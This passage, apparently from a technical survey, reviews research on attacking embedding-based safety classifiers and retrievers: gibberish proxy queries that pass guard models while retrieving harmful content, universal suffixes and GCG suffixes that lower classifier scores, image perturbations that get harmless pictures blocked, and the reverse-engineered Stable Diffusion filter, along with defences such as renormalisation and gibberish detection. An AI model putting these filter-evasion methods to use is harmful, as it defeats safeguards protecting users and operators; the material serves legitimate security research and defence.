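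| Matching an intent | 89.1% | 75.8% | 22.5% | 0.8% |
| Choosing a tool | 70.5% | 55.8% | 23.9% | 0.6% |
| Finding a document | 53.0% | 34.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

The results for random strings rule out the possibility that any noise would work. A gradient-based search modelled on HotFlip did worse than the gradient-free search in all eight comparisons, across four tasks and two encoders, with the same goal, permitted strings and number of trials. An attacker who can run the encoder therefore doesn't need its gradients. Gradients may still help in other attacks, because the comparison tested only one way of using them, and first-order estimates are unreliable for large jumps between tokens. The gradient-free search took about 5 to 15 seconds per text query on a high-end graphics card, and after 4% of the trials the intent proxies already kept the top result 68% of the time.

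### Passing the safety classifier

For harmful queries, Gupta and colleagues used a looser criterion. The proxy's top result only had to belong to the same category of harm as the original's. An attack succeeded if the classifier blocked the original query, admitted the proxy, and the category stayed the same. The joint bypass rate is the share of blocked queries for which this happened. These are the results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with 500 queries per row:

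| Safety classifier | Retriever's encoder | Original queries blocked | Proxies blocked | Joint bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | BGE-base | 99.0% | 1.6% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 99.0% | 2.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | Jina v5 Nano | 99.0% | 1.0% | 82.2% |
| Granite Guardian | BGE-base | 98.6% | 24.6% | 56.6% |
| Granite Guardian | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 98.6% | 17.0% | 55.0% |
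| Granite Guardian | Jina v5 Nano | 98.6% | 25.6% | 62.9% |

With Qwen3Guard, nearly all the failures happened because the retriever returned a different category. If the system forwards five results and one match is enough, the joint bypass rate for BGE-base rises from 73.3% to 93.5%.

These rates lack a baseline for chance. The published retrieval results for random strings can't serve as one because they come from ordinary tasks that required an exact item match, and matching a category is easier. If there were 20 equally common categories, one random result would match 5% of the time, and at least one of five would match 23% of the time. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 73.3%, but it could account for a noticeable part of the 93.5%.

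The proxies may not be entirely meaningless. The search could not reuse any word of three or more letters from the query, but shorter fragments can still hint at the subject. The published string for a question about milk and mucus contains "mu" once and "lk" twice. Shuffling the fragments removed most of the effect, but the shuffled strings still did far better than random ones, so part of the information lies in which fragments the search chose. Granite Guardian blocked 17% to 26% of the proxies in the table but at most 0.6% of random strings, which suggests that it also detected something in them. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the rate of matching top results on the intent task fell from 89% to 43% when the search could use only single characters, and rose to 95% with three-character fragments. These differences could also be due to the number of fragments available to the search.

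In most of these bypasses, the strings contained no readable request, so the safety classifiers reasonably treated them much like other noise. The bypasses worked because the retriever could still act on those strings.

In a last test, Gupta and colleagues checked which images the proxies would retrieve. They took 50 image captions that Qwen3Guard had blocked and the captions' 50 proxies, all of which it had admitted. They used the proxies to search 10,000 pictures, half from a dataset of risky images and half from an ordinary photo collection. The top picture was sexual for 45 of the 50 proxies. A vision model then described each top picture without seeing the query, and Qwen3Guard flagged 38 of the 50 descriptions. The 45 out of 50 isn't a bypass rate for all queries, because the test included only proxies that Qwen3Guard had already admitted.

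None of this work attacked an embedding-based safety classifier. A classifier that used the retriever's encoder might resist the method better, since the search keeps the proxy's embedding close to that of the blocked query. In one published example from PKU-SafeRLHF, similarity to the closest harmful item fell from 0.827 for the query to 0.724 for the proxy. A filter with that item on its list would have blocked both at a threshold of 0.70, but only the query at 0.75.

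### Why a rough match is enough

Gupta and colleagues explain the retrieval results with a bound on how much any score can change. Let Q be the query's embedding, Q* the proxy's and A the embedding of any item in the collection, all with length 1. If c is the cosine similarity between Q and Q*, the squared distance between them is

|Q − Q*|² = 1 + 1 − 2c = 2 − 2c

The item's score changes by (Q − Q*) · A. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and A has length 1, so

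change in score ≤ √(2 − 2c)

This limit holds for every item, including those the attacker has never seen. At c = 0.99, the limit is 0.14. If an item scores 0.90 and the system's threshold is 0.75, the proxy scores at least 0.76 and also passes.

The proxies were much less similar to their queries than that. On PKU-SafeRLHF with BGE-base, c averaged 0.81, which allows an item's score to change by about 0.62. The top item could lose that much while the runner-up gained as much, so the bound guarantees the same top result only if the lead is more than 1.23. Real leads are much smaller. In one example, a request to book a flight, the two best tools scored 0.918 and 0.893. Guaranteeing their order with a lead of 0.025 would require c above 0.9999. The order stayed the same even though c was 0.952.

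The bound is therefore correct but too loose to explain the results by itself. Even the tighter angle bound from earlier would allow an item's similarity to fall from 0.83 to about 0.35 at c = 0.81. The measured changes were much smaller. On the intent task with BGE-base, the original query's top result had a median similarity of 0.862 to the query and 0.832 to the proxy. The score fell for 80% of the proxies, but 89% of those still had the same top result.

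High-dimensional geometry better explains why the ranking mostly survives. The worst case requires the proxy's embedding to differ from the query's in exactly the most damaging direction. If it differs in a random direction, an item that scored s with the query scores about c × s with the proxy, plus or minus a small random amount. For example, if c is 0.81, items that scored 0.83 and 0.74 with the query score about 0.67 and 0.60 with the proxy. With 768-dimensional embeddings, the random amount is typically only about 0.01, for the same reason that random noise hardly changes a linear score, so all the scores shrink by nearly the same factor.

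The actual proxies kept even more of the score than this model predicts. On the intent task, c × s is about 0.85 × 0.86, or 0.73, but the measured value was 0.83. The remaining difference between the two embeddings apparently wasn't random, and it reduced the similarity to the top item less than a random difference would have.

### What weakened the effect

The proxies worked poorly with encoders other than the one they were built for. The table compares switching encoders with two changes to the retrieval system, again by how often the top result stayed the same.

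| Task | BGE-base | Same proxies, Qwen3 encoder | Late interaction | BGE-base, then reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching an intent | 89.1% | 8.5% | 23.0% | 1.8% |
| Choosing a tool | 70.5% | 6.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |
| Finding a document | 53.0% | 2.1% | 11.3% | 2.7% |

Poor transfer protects a system only if the attacker doesn't know its encoder. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could prepare proxies for several popular encoders and try each in turn. Using a larger encoder didn't help. On the intent task, the top result stayed the same 83% of the time with Qwen3's 0.6-billion-parameter encoder and 93% with its 8-billion-parameter one.

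Late interaction keeps a separate vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. The retriever matches each query token with the most similar token in a document and adds up the similarities. An attacker therefore has to imitate many vectors at once. For this test, Gupta and colleagues built new proxies against the late-interaction model, ColBERTv2, so the lower rates aren't merely due to proxies failing to transfer from another model.

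Reranking had the largest effect. A retriever first selects 100 candidates by their embeddings, then a second model reads the query together with each candidate and reorders them. A meaningless query gives the second model little basis for ranking the candidates. But the search wasn't designed to fool that model, so the table doesn't show how reranking would fare against an adaptive attack, one designed to defeat the defence. Song and colleagues' method can target models that read two texts together, so an attacker with access to the reranker might be able to include it in the search. Reranking also made intent matching less accurate for legitimate users. The correct intent came first for 94% of original queries without reranking and 59% with it, although accuracy on document search hardly changed.

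The simplest remedy was a small classifier trained to recognise gibberish. It rejected every text proxy, which reduced the joint bypass rate for text to zero. It also rejected between 1.0% and 4.4% of the original safety queries, depending on the dataset. Those queries were ordinary sentences, so the false positive rate could be higher on product codes, programming questions or messages full of typing errors. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their search did not optimise for natural-sounding text. The fluent collisions from 2020 suggest that an attacker could do so, though similarity would probably fall. A gibberish detector for text also cannot catch image proxies.

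### Cosine similarity compared with entailment

Many papers on text attacks use cosine similarity to check that an attack preserved the meaning of a text. They set a floor, such as 0.8, and count an altered text as a success if its similarity to the original is above the floor and it changes the model's decision. This check can fail badly. On the intent task, the proxies' average similarity to the original queries was 0.91 with the small Qwen3 encoder, so most of them would pass a floor of 0.8 as faithful rewordings. Even random strings averaged 0.60 with that encoder, compared with 0.11 with Jina v5 Nano.

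In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) compared a cosine floor with a stricter check. They gave language models a passage and a question about it, then altered the question to make the models give answers unfaithful to the passage. One attack, a version of GCG, replaced words in the question. A BERT model proposed replacements that fit the context, a cosine floor removed those that changed the question's embedding too much, and the gradient helped choose among the rest.

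The stricter check used a language model to judge entailment in both directions. The original and altered questions had to imply each other, with no important information added or lost, and have the same correct answer. Running this check on thousands of candidates would have taken too much computation, so the search used the cosine floor, and the entailment check ran at the end. The table shows the share of apparently successful attacks that the entailment check rejected.

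| Cosine floor | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 93% | 85% |
| 0.80 | 86% | 92% |
| 0.85 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 75% | 80% |

With floors from 0.75 to 0.85, every attack appeared to succeed before the final check, which then rejected between 85% and 93% of them. (At 0.99 the paper lists lower rejection rates, 60% and 67%, because it divides by all the questions instead of by the apparent successes.)

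The published fractions are consistent with only 12 to 15 questions per row, so each row has at most three surviving attacks, and the differences between neighbouring floors mean little. The overall pattern is clearer, since about 8 of the 81 attacks in the first three rows survived if those counts are right.

The judge also makes mistakes. Sharma and colleagues had two people check 150 examples from all their attacks, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.68 between the judge and one person, 0.64 between the judge and the other, and 0.63 between the two people, so the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The judge was sometimes too lenient. One GCG attack that the paper presents as a success changed a question about the total number of shares into one about the "total number per share", which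 has a different meaning.

High rejection rates are less surprising because the search accepts any question above the similarity floor that changes the model's answer. Changing the meaning of a text is often the easiest way to change a model's answer or lower a safety classifier's score. A pair of texts that an attack has selected may therefore differ more in meaning than an ordinary pair with the same cosine similarity.

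A very high similarity floor helps but isn't reliable. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) had people rate 100 altered texts at each of five floors from 0.95 to 0.99, with ten ratings per text. On average, they agreed that texts at a floor of 0.98 preserved the meaning. For single-word swaps, the study chose a floor of 0.9, stricter than the 0.8 in the HotFlip experiment on film reviews. But in the test by Sharma and colleagues, most attacks that met a floor of 0.99 were still invalid. The two studies used different texts, attacks and standards of equivalence, so neither number will necessarily suit another encoder.

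The strict check also changed which attacks looked strong. In the main experiments, GCG with a floor of 0.99 succeeded on 0% to 27% of the questions that a model had first answered faithfully. An attack that has a language model rephrase the whole question succeeded on 15% to 61%. It seems hard to change a model's behaviour by swapping individual words without also changing the question.

A cosine floor shows only that the altered text stayed close to the original under one encoder, so an attack's reported success rate is better read as an upper limit on the rate of bypasses that preserve meaning. Suppose 80% of blocked texts can be altered to bypass a filter while staying above a floor of 0.8. If 90% of those successes would fail an entailment check, the bypass rate with meaning preserved is only 8%. The 90% figure comes from a different task and may not apply to safety filters, but the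 possible gap is large enough to justify running the check.

Human ratings are one way to check whether an attack preserves meaning. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports the automatic success rate next to an estimate of the real rate, based on whether people think the meaning survived. If an attack preserves meaning, the two rates should be nearly equal. Another precaution is to keep the encoder that measures similarity out of the search. Addepalli and colleagues define closeness by cosine similarity, but they acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this measure, so they generate their prompts without using the encoder.

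When an attacker aims to affect a system, a researcher can also measure that effect directly. Gupta and colleagues checked what the retriever returned, so it did not matter that the proxies lacked meaning.

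## Attacks with full access to the classifier

An attacker can preserve a request's meaning by leaving its text unchanged and adding a suffix. The chatbot can still read the request, so the attacker only has to find a suffix that moves the embedding far enough to change the classifier's decision. Researchers have tried this on classifiers whose parameters they had, and the results varied considerably with the model they built the suffix for.

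### A direction that all texts share

Many encoders give all their embeddings a common direction. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, measured this direction and built an attack on it. They averaged the embeddings of 1,000 English Wikipedia entries for each of five encoders. Two random entries had an average similarity of 0.36 with nomic-embed-text-v1, 0.71 with sentence-t5-base and 0.81 with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model used as an encoder. If the embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, they would nearly cancel out, and both their average and this similarity would be close to zero.

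Let ē be the average of all the embeddings, each of length 1. The dot product of an embedding x with ē equals the average of its dot products with every text, so

average similarity of x to all texts = |ē| × cos φ

where φ is the angle between x and ē. Averaging this over all texts gives |ē|². For sentence-t5-base, |ē| is therefore √0.71, or 0.84, and a typical text lies about 33 degrees from the mean direction. A text can become more similar to texts in general only by turning towards that direction, and its average similarity can't exceed 0.84. The strongest suffixes that Liang and colleagues found raised the average from 0.71 to 0.79, which corresponds to a turn from about 33 degrees to about 20.

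The paper makes this argument in two propositions. Both assume a suffix that gives any text a similarity of at least cos θ to every other text. The first proves that the text with the suffix then has a similarity of at least √(1 − tan²θ) to the mean direction, and the second proves the same bound for the principal singular vector, the direction that accounts for the largest share of the embeddings' squared length. The two directions were almost identical for all five encoders.

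If cos θ is 0.95, the bound is 0.94, but the real suffixes were much weaker. If cos θ is 0.79, the bound is 0.63, or 51 degrees, which is further from the mean direction than an ordinary text is. If cos θ is below about 0.71, the formula has no real solution. The equation above gives a simpler and stronger lower bound, cos θ / |ē|, on the similarity to the mean direction. In practice, the equation lets the attacker aim at one fixed direction instead of comparing every text with every other.

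A toy example shows why turning an embedding towards the mean can hide harm. Suppose the first number of an embedding is the part that all texts share, and the second separates harmful texts from harmless ones. A harmful text is at (0.8, 0.6), a harmless one is at (0.8, −0.6), and a filter blocks any text whose second number is at least 0.3. A suffix that turns the harmful text's embedding towards the mean might move it to (0.96, 0.28), which the filter allows. Because the embedding's length is fixed at 1, increasing the shared part shrinks the part that carries the meaning.

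The same suffix can also make a harmful text less similar, and a harmless text more similar, to an entry on a filter's list of forbidden examples. If (0.8, 0.6) is on the list, the harmful text's similarity to it falls from 1.00 to 0.94. The harmless text moves to (0.96, −0.28), and its similarity to the forbidden example rises from 0.28 to 0.60. An attacker could use the first effect to get past a filter with a high similarity threshold, and the second to make a filter with a low threshold block harmless texts. Liang and colleagues tested only learned heads, so how much this matters for list-based filters is unknown.

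They instead explain the attack with the thin-surface argument from earlier. Ordinary embeddings lie in a narrow band around the mean direction, and a suffix moves a text out of the band, into a region where the classifier had no training data. But they also tried suffixes that push texts out of the other side of the band, away from the mean, and these raised the AUC. The shrinking of the meaningful part explains this better, because on sentence-t5-base that part shrinks from about 0.54 to 0.35 when a text turns towards the mean but grows to 0.61 when it turns away. The test isn't decisive, because the suffixes that pushed away from the mean moved the texts only about 5 degrees, compared with 12 for the others.

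Liang and colleagues also looked for suffixes that make a text less similar to a simplified version of itself. On sentence-t5-base, the best single-token suffix lowered the similarity from 0.96 to 0.89. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best one lowered it from 0.97 to 0.34, so a suffix could make two versions of the same article look unrelated.

### What the gradient contributed

The slowest of the paper's three searches appends every token in the vocabulary to sample texts and measures the result. For sentence-t5-base, testing all 32,100 tokens took 16 hours on a high-end graphics card. A faster search embeds each token on its own, shortlists those closest to the mean direction, and tests only the shortlist on real texts. It needs no gradients and took 13 seconds.

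The third search uses gradients to measure, for each sample text, how a token vector placed after the text would turn the embedding towards the mean direction. It adds up these gradients over all the texts and shortlists the tokens whose vectors align most closely with the sum. As in GCG, the gradient is used only to make the shortlist, and the search then chooses from the shortlist by true score. A token that helps with one text and hurts with another gets a low total, so the search favours suffixes that work on almost any text. The search took 72 seconds.

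The gradient made little difference in finding single-token suffixes. The two strongest for raising similarity ranked first and second on the gradient-free shortlist, and first and fourth on the gradient-based one. An attacker therefore only needs to be able to run the encoder to identify such suffixes, as Gupta and colleagues also found for their meaningless queries. Of the three methods, only the gradient search could find suffixes of several tokens. The published multi-token suffixes were weaker than single tokens at raising similarity (0.75 against 0.79) and slightly better at separating a text from its simplified version (0.85 against 0.89, where lower is stronger).

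It is less clear why an ordinary vocabulary would contain such tokens. Liang and colleagues suggest that training moves the vectors of common tokens away from the harmful region but rarely updates those of rare tokens, a few of which happen to start there. They recommend removing rare tokens from the vocabulary or resetting their vectors, but do not report testing either.

### The effect on classifiers

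To measure the suffixes' effect, they trained three kinds of classifier head on embeddings of texts from JailbreakBench, which includes 100 harmful instructions. Some heads classified inputs and others classified a chatbot's outputs. With sentence-t5-base, the suffixes brought the AUC of every head close to chance. The table gives the results for logistic heads that classify inputs, with three larger encoders and several suffixes for each encoder.

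| Encoder | AUC without suffix | AUC with suffixes from other encoders | AUC with suffixes found on this encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.86 | 0.59–0.81 | 0.60–0.76 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.97 | 0.73–0.90 | 0.75–0.87 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 0.95 | 0.63–0.86 | Not reported |

The best suffix found on gte-Qwen2-7B itself lowered AUC from 0.86 to 0.60. The paper gives no bypass rate, but one can be estimated by assuming that the scores in each class follow normal distributions with the same spread and that only the harmful texts carry the suffix. With the threshold set to block 5% of harmless texts, the classifier would catch about 45% of harmful texts before the attack and 10% after it, so about 78% of the harmful texts it originally blocked would get through.

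The output classifiers did even worse. With gte-Qwen2-7B, the logistic head's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.23, so a random harmful answer scored above a random harmless one only 23% of the time. An AUC this far below chance suggests that Liang and colleagues added the suffix only to harmful texts, though they don't specify this. If the scores of both classes had shifted in the same way, their order would mostly have stayed the same. Adding the suffix only to harmful texts would be a realistic test, because an attacker has no reason to add suffixes to other people's harmless messages.

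Suffixes found on one encoder worked about as well on a second encoder as suffixes found on the second encoder itself. This is surprising because Gupta and colleagues' proxies lost most of their effect on a different encoder. However, a proxy has to land near one particular point, while these suffixes only have to push a text in a general direction, and several encoders may react to the same odd words in the same way. Also, some of the suffixes tested on e5-mistral came from SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which is built on the same base language model.

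The paper does not compare its suffixes with random ones. Adding almost any irrelevant words to only the harmful texts might lower their scores, which would look like successful transfer. The suffixes that pushed texts away from the mean serve as a partial control, because they were also irrelevant words and did not harm the classifier's performance, but the paper reports results for them only on the smaller encoders. The samples are also small. Even if all 100 harmful instructions and as many harmless ones were used for testing, an AUC of 0.60 would have a standard error of about 0.04. The fall from 0.86 is much larger than that, but the difference between 0.59 and 0.60 is well within sampling error.

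### Twelve chatbot conversations

Liang and colleagues also tried their suffixes on four public chatbots of early 2025 (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and SparkDesk). They asked the chatbot to include the suffix in its answer to get past a filter on outputs. They present 12 pairs of conversations in which the chatbot refused a request without the suffix and answered the same request once the suffix was added.

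These examples are anecdotal, since the paper doesn't report how many attempts failed or whether any success could be repeated, and a chatbot can refuse a request once and answer it the next time without any attack. It is also not known whether these services used embedding filters. In one of the pairs, Qwen refused politely and offered to help with a different story, which reads like the model's own reply and not a filter's error message. With the suffix, Qwen gave nearly the same warning and then wrote a story outline that it described as avoiding explicit violence. The request to repeat a strange word may have distracted the chatbot, rather than the suffix working through its effect on embeddings.

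### Subtracting the mean

The proposed repair removes the common direction. The operator estimates ē from a large number of ordinary texts, subtracts it from every embedding, and rescales the result to length 1:

new embedding = (e − ē) / |e − ē|

In the toy filter, ē is (0.8, 0). The harmful text at (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0, 1), and the version with the suffix, at (0.96, 0.28), becomes (0.50, 0.87). The original threshold was half the harmful text's second number, so the equivalent threshold is now 0.5, and the filter blocks both versions.

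The rescaling matters as much as the subtraction. For a logistic head, subtracting the same vector from every embedding only changes the constant in the score, which the head can already adjust during training. Rescaling afterwards restores the part of the embedding that the suffix had shrunk.

On sentence-t5-base, this renormalisation removed most or all of the fall in AUC. It also raised the AUC on texts without suffixes, so an operator might want it even without an attacker. Standardisation, a common alternative that also divides each entry by its usual spread, gave little protection. Liang and colleagues attribute this to how little embeddings vary along the mean direction. Dividing by that small spread magnifies the movement that the suffix causes.

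The experiment tested renormalisation only against suffixes found beforehand, not against an adaptive attack. The claim that renormalisation eradicates the risk is therefore supported only for those suffixes. In the toy filter, a stronger suffix that moves the harmful text to (0.995, 0.10) still works, because the renormalised embedding is (0.89, 0.46) and 0.46 is below the threshold of 0.5. More generally, subtraction and rescaling are smooth, so an attacker with full access can compute gradients through them and look for other directions that lower the score. Renormalisation may make that search harder, but this experiment can't establish how much.

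### GCG against a fine-tuned classifier

Leong directly attacked a DeBERTa-v3-base classifier fine-tuned on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. The classifier blocks any prompt that scores at least 0.5. Leong used GCG to search for a separate suffix for each of 100 harmful prompts, and measured the results by counting individual prompts, which is clearer than using AUC.

After the attack, 49 prompts scored below the threshold, but two of them had started below it, so the attack succeeded on 47. At most 98 prompts were blocked before the attack, so the bypass rate was at least 48%. In a reviewed set of 22 successful attacks, 20 prompts fell from a score of at least 0.95 to 0.01 or less, so a modest change to the threshold wouldn't have stopped them.

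Leong tried two attacks without gradients on the same classifier:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Prompts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | Gradients and scores | 100 | 47% |
| Jailbreak templates | Ready-made wording | Not stated | 1% |
| Repeated paraphrasing | Scores | 30 | 3.3% |

WildGuardMix contains similar templates, so the classifier had effectively trained on this attack. Leong didn't test methods that evolve new templates by trial and selection. In the paraphrasing attack, the language model GPT-5.1 rewrote each prompt 20 times and received the classifier's score after each attempt. One of the 30 prompts evaded the classifier, with a score of 0.47.

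The two attacks tried very different numbers of candidates, so the comparison doesn't show that gradients are about 14 times as effective as paraphrasing. The paraphraser made 600 attempts in all, 6% of the 10,000 Leong had planned (100 prompts with 100 attempts each). GCG ran for hundreds of rounds per prompt and scored many candidates in each round, so it ran the classifier thousands of times per prompt.

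One success in 600 attempts is a rate of about 0.17% per attempt. If that rate stayed constant, 100 attempts per prompt would succeed on about 15% of prompts, and reaching GCG's 47% would take about 380 attempts per prompt. These estimates are very uncertain because they rest on a single success. The 95% confidence interval for 1 out of 30 is 0.6% to 16.7%, which becomes about 3% to 60% at 100 attempts. The real rate could also rise as the paraphraser learns from the scores, or level off if some prompts can't be disguised.

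The experiment therefore gives good evidence that this classifier is vulnerable to GCG and weak evidence that it resists persistent paraphrasing. GCG leaves the original request in the prompt, while a paraphrase can score low because it has lost the harmful meaning. Leong planned to have a judge check for this but didn't. Skipping the check doesn't inflate the paraphrasing result by much, since there was only one success, but it would matter in a larger trial.

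Suffixes that fooled DeBERTa were of little use against another classifier, Llama Guard 3. Leong tried 50 of them, and none brought Llama Guard 3's score below its threshold, though some did reduce the score, for example from about 0.99 to 0.81. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%. Because the suffixes are specific to DeBERTa, a second classifier can detect many of the attacks.

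### The suffixes that Reflex-Guard blocked

Ahmed and colleagues got the opposite result with Reflex-Guard, which puts a small classifier head on frozen BGE-small embeddings. They added what they call GCG-style suffixes to 60 harmful prompts and tested them on their most accurate head, an ensemble of decision trees. The ensemble blocked all 60 at the default threshold of 0.25, with an average harm probability of 0.79. They conclude that the harmful request dominates the embedding, and that averaging over the tokens reduces the mostly meaningless noise added by the suffix.

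The averaging argument holds for random noise but not for a suffix designed to move the embedding. In a toy example, a request and a suffix have 20 tokens each, every token vector has length 1, and all the request's vectors point in the same direction. If the suffix's vectors point in random directions, they mostly cancel. Their average has a length of only about 0.22, and the combined embedding turns about 13 degrees away from the request's. If the attacker chooses suffix tokens whose vectors all point in one direction, at a right angle to the request's, nothing cancels and the embedding turns 45 degrees. Here too, a gradient search can find token combinations that random noise misses.

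A likelier explanation is that nobody had optimised these suffixes against Reflex-Guard. GCG was designed to make chatbots comply, and its objective does not include lowering a filter's score. Ahmed and colleagues don't say which model their suffixes were built for, but they did not test white-box attackers. The filter's tree-based head also has no useful gradient, so GCG could not have attacked the complete filter without a substitute head.

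Two predictions follow from this explanation, and both can be tested against other experiments. The first is that suffixes built for one model should mostly fail on an unrelated one. All 50 DeBERTa suffixes failed on Llama Guard, which fits this prediction. Leong also had 20 large language models rate 49 harmful prompts with and without suffixes built for DeBERTa. The average ratings hardly changed, and only 59 of the 980 prompt-model pairs went from a dangerous rating to a safe one. These models evidently still recognised the request, as Reflex-Guard did.

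The second prediction is that suffixes built for an embedding classifier should evade it even though the prompt still contains the harmful request. In the DeBERTa experiment, they succeeded on 47 of the 100 prompts. DeBERTa is an imperfect comparison for Reflex-Guard because its encoder was fine-tuned along with its head. The classifiers of Liang and colleagues are closer because they use a separate head on a general-purpose encoder, and suffixes sharply lowered their AUC too.

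Suffixes in that study transferred between encoders, so a suffix can evidently work on a model it wasn't built for. But those suffixes were all meant to move embeddings, not to make a chatbot compliant. A direct test would optimise suffixes against BGE-small with a logistic head and then try them on Reflex-Guard's other heads.

Another of the paper's own results counts against the idea that the harmful request always dominates. DrAttack, which breaks up a request and hides the pieces in harmless-looking instructions, got all 60 of its test prompts past Reflex-Guard at the default threshold without using the filter's gradients. Wording that looked like research or teaching was enough to outweigh the request.

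Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering the threshold to 0.03 blocks all 60 of these prompts and none of 2,000 harmless ones, but the published numbers contradict each other. The paper gives most of the DrAttack prompts probabilities between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would let them through. It also says that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, but the same head's accuracy and recall imply that it blocked about 5% of harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.25.

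These contradictions are a reason to give the suffix result less weight as well. The paper doesn't report how the 60 prompts scored without their suffixes, so an average of 0.79 could mean that the suffixes did nothing, or that they lowered the scores considerably without reaching 0.25.

### Making harmless images look harmful

An attacker can also use the gradient in the other direction, to raise the score of something harmless until the classifier blocks it. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this attack on images in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. In their scenario, an attacker publishes slightly altered photographs of ordinary scenes, and other people download them and use them in legitimate requests, such as editing a picture or asking a question about it. The safety classifier rejects these requests, so the attacker denies people the service without breaking into it or overloading it.

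The attack was run on four open guard models. Unlike the simple embedding filters described earlier, these are language models that take an image and a request as input and write a verdict. Each first passes the image through a vision encoder, and the attack targets the resulting embedding.

The search has two goals. One is to raise the probability that the guard answers "unsafe" to some sample requests. The other is to bring the picture's embedding close to those of a collection of harmful images. For this second goal, it minimises

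loss = −log [ (1/N) Σ exp(sⱼ/τ) ]

where sⱼ is the cosine similarity to the j-th of N harmful images and τ is a temperature, as in the loss that trains encoders. The formula gives most weight to whichever harmful images are already closest. With a τ of 0.1 and similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, for instance, the closer image gets about 95% of the weight. The search can thus move towards the nearest kind of harmful content instead of a distant average. With a single harmful image as its target, the attack succeeded 38% of the time, and with 100 it succeeded 85% of the time.

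Shi and colleagues sampled 100 ordinary photographs from each of two collections and discarded any that Llama Guard 3 Vision already considered unsafe. The paper doesn't give the number left. Because the attacker can't know what a user will ask, the main test paired each picture with ten new requests written for it. These are the shares blocked for one collection, TextVQA, under the looser of two limits on how much a picture could change:

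| Guard model | Unaltered pictures, new requests | Attack on the verdict only, new requests | Attack with both goals, new requests | Attack with both goals, requests used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.0% | 68.7% | 82.8% | 98.9% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 0.0% | 62.3% | 79.2% | 98.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 0.0% | 64.8% | 85.9% | 97.1% |
| ShieldVLM | 0.4% | 62.3% | 75.6% | 95.3% |

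The attack succeeded on between 75.6% and 85.9% of new requests. An earlier method that targeted only the classifier's verdict did nearly as well on the requests used to optimise it, at 96.5% for Llama Guard, but its success rate fell much more on new ones. Matching harmful embeddings evidently made the attack depend less on the wording of the request. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama Guard the pictures without text, it still blocked 75% to 78% of them.

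The attacker could also choose which type of harm Llama Guard reported. By matching only harmful images of one type, the researchers made it report violent crimes for 80.6% of the harmless pictures, or sex-related crimes for 79.8%. If a service logs such reports or punishes users for them, a user could face worse consequences than a rejected request.

Pictures built for one guard had almost no effect on the others, which blocked between 0.7% and 3.7% of them. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the guards' different vision encoders. They consider it convenient for an attacker who runs a competing service and doesn't want to disrupt their own. The poor transfer also limits the danger, because the attacker has to know which guard a service uses and have its parameters. That is plausible for these open models but much less so for a company's private classifier.

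The evidence that people wouldn't notice the changes is weaker. The study relies on example pictures and on LPIPS, a computed measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images, and no people rated the pictures. LPIPS averaged 0.21 and 0.31 under the two limits, values that are not obviously small. Ordinary image processing made the attack less successful. Under the stricter limit, success against Llama Guard fell from 78.4% to 71.2% after JPEG compression, to 67.0% after one kind of blurring and to 61.4% after another. The attacker hadn't prepared the pictures for this processing, so an attack designed to withstand it might lose less.

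If a filter blocks pictures whose embeddings are too similar to forbidden examples, lowering its similarity threshold catches more disguised harmful pictures but also makes it easier for an attacker to get harmless ones blocked. Suppose a harmless picture has a cosine similarity of 0.50 to the closest forbidden example. With a threshold of 0.80, the attacker has to turn the picture's embedding by 23 degrees to get it blocked. With a threshold of 0.64, 10 degrees is enough.

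## Evidence from deployed filters

Companies rarely publish the filters that protect their services, so outside testers usually have to work without gradients. The image generator Stable Diffusion is an exception. Its developers released it in August 2022 with a safety filter whose code and parameters anyone could download, so researchers can examine an embedding filter that wasn't built for an experiment.

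### The Stable Diffusion filter

Stable Diffusion's developers didn't document how its safety filter worked. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) explains it based on the code. The filter computes a CLIP embedding of each generated picture and compares it with 17 fixed embeddings, each of which represents a forbidden concept and has its own threshold. If the picture's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image.

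Three more "special care" embeddings make the filter stricter. Closeness to one of them doesn't block a picture by itself, but it lowers the other 17 thresholds. The rule is therefore

block if sᵢ > Tᵢ − a for any i from 1 to 17

where sᵢ is the similarity to concept i, Tᵢ is its threshold, and a is zero unless the picture is close to a special care concept. For example, suppose two concepts have thresholds of 0.20 and 0.25, and a picture scores 0.17 and 0.24. The filter allows it. If the picture is also close to a special care concept and a is 0.02, the second threshold falls to 0.23 and the filter blocks the picture.

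The fixed embeddings come from short texts, which can be compared with images because CLIP places pictures near their captions. The developers published the embeddings but not the texts. Rando and colleagues recovered the texts with a dictionary attack, the method used to guess weak passwords. They embedded a long list of candidate words and looked for matches, finding 15 of the 17 texts exactly and near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concepts were sexual, and none covered violence or gore. The special care concepts all referred to children.

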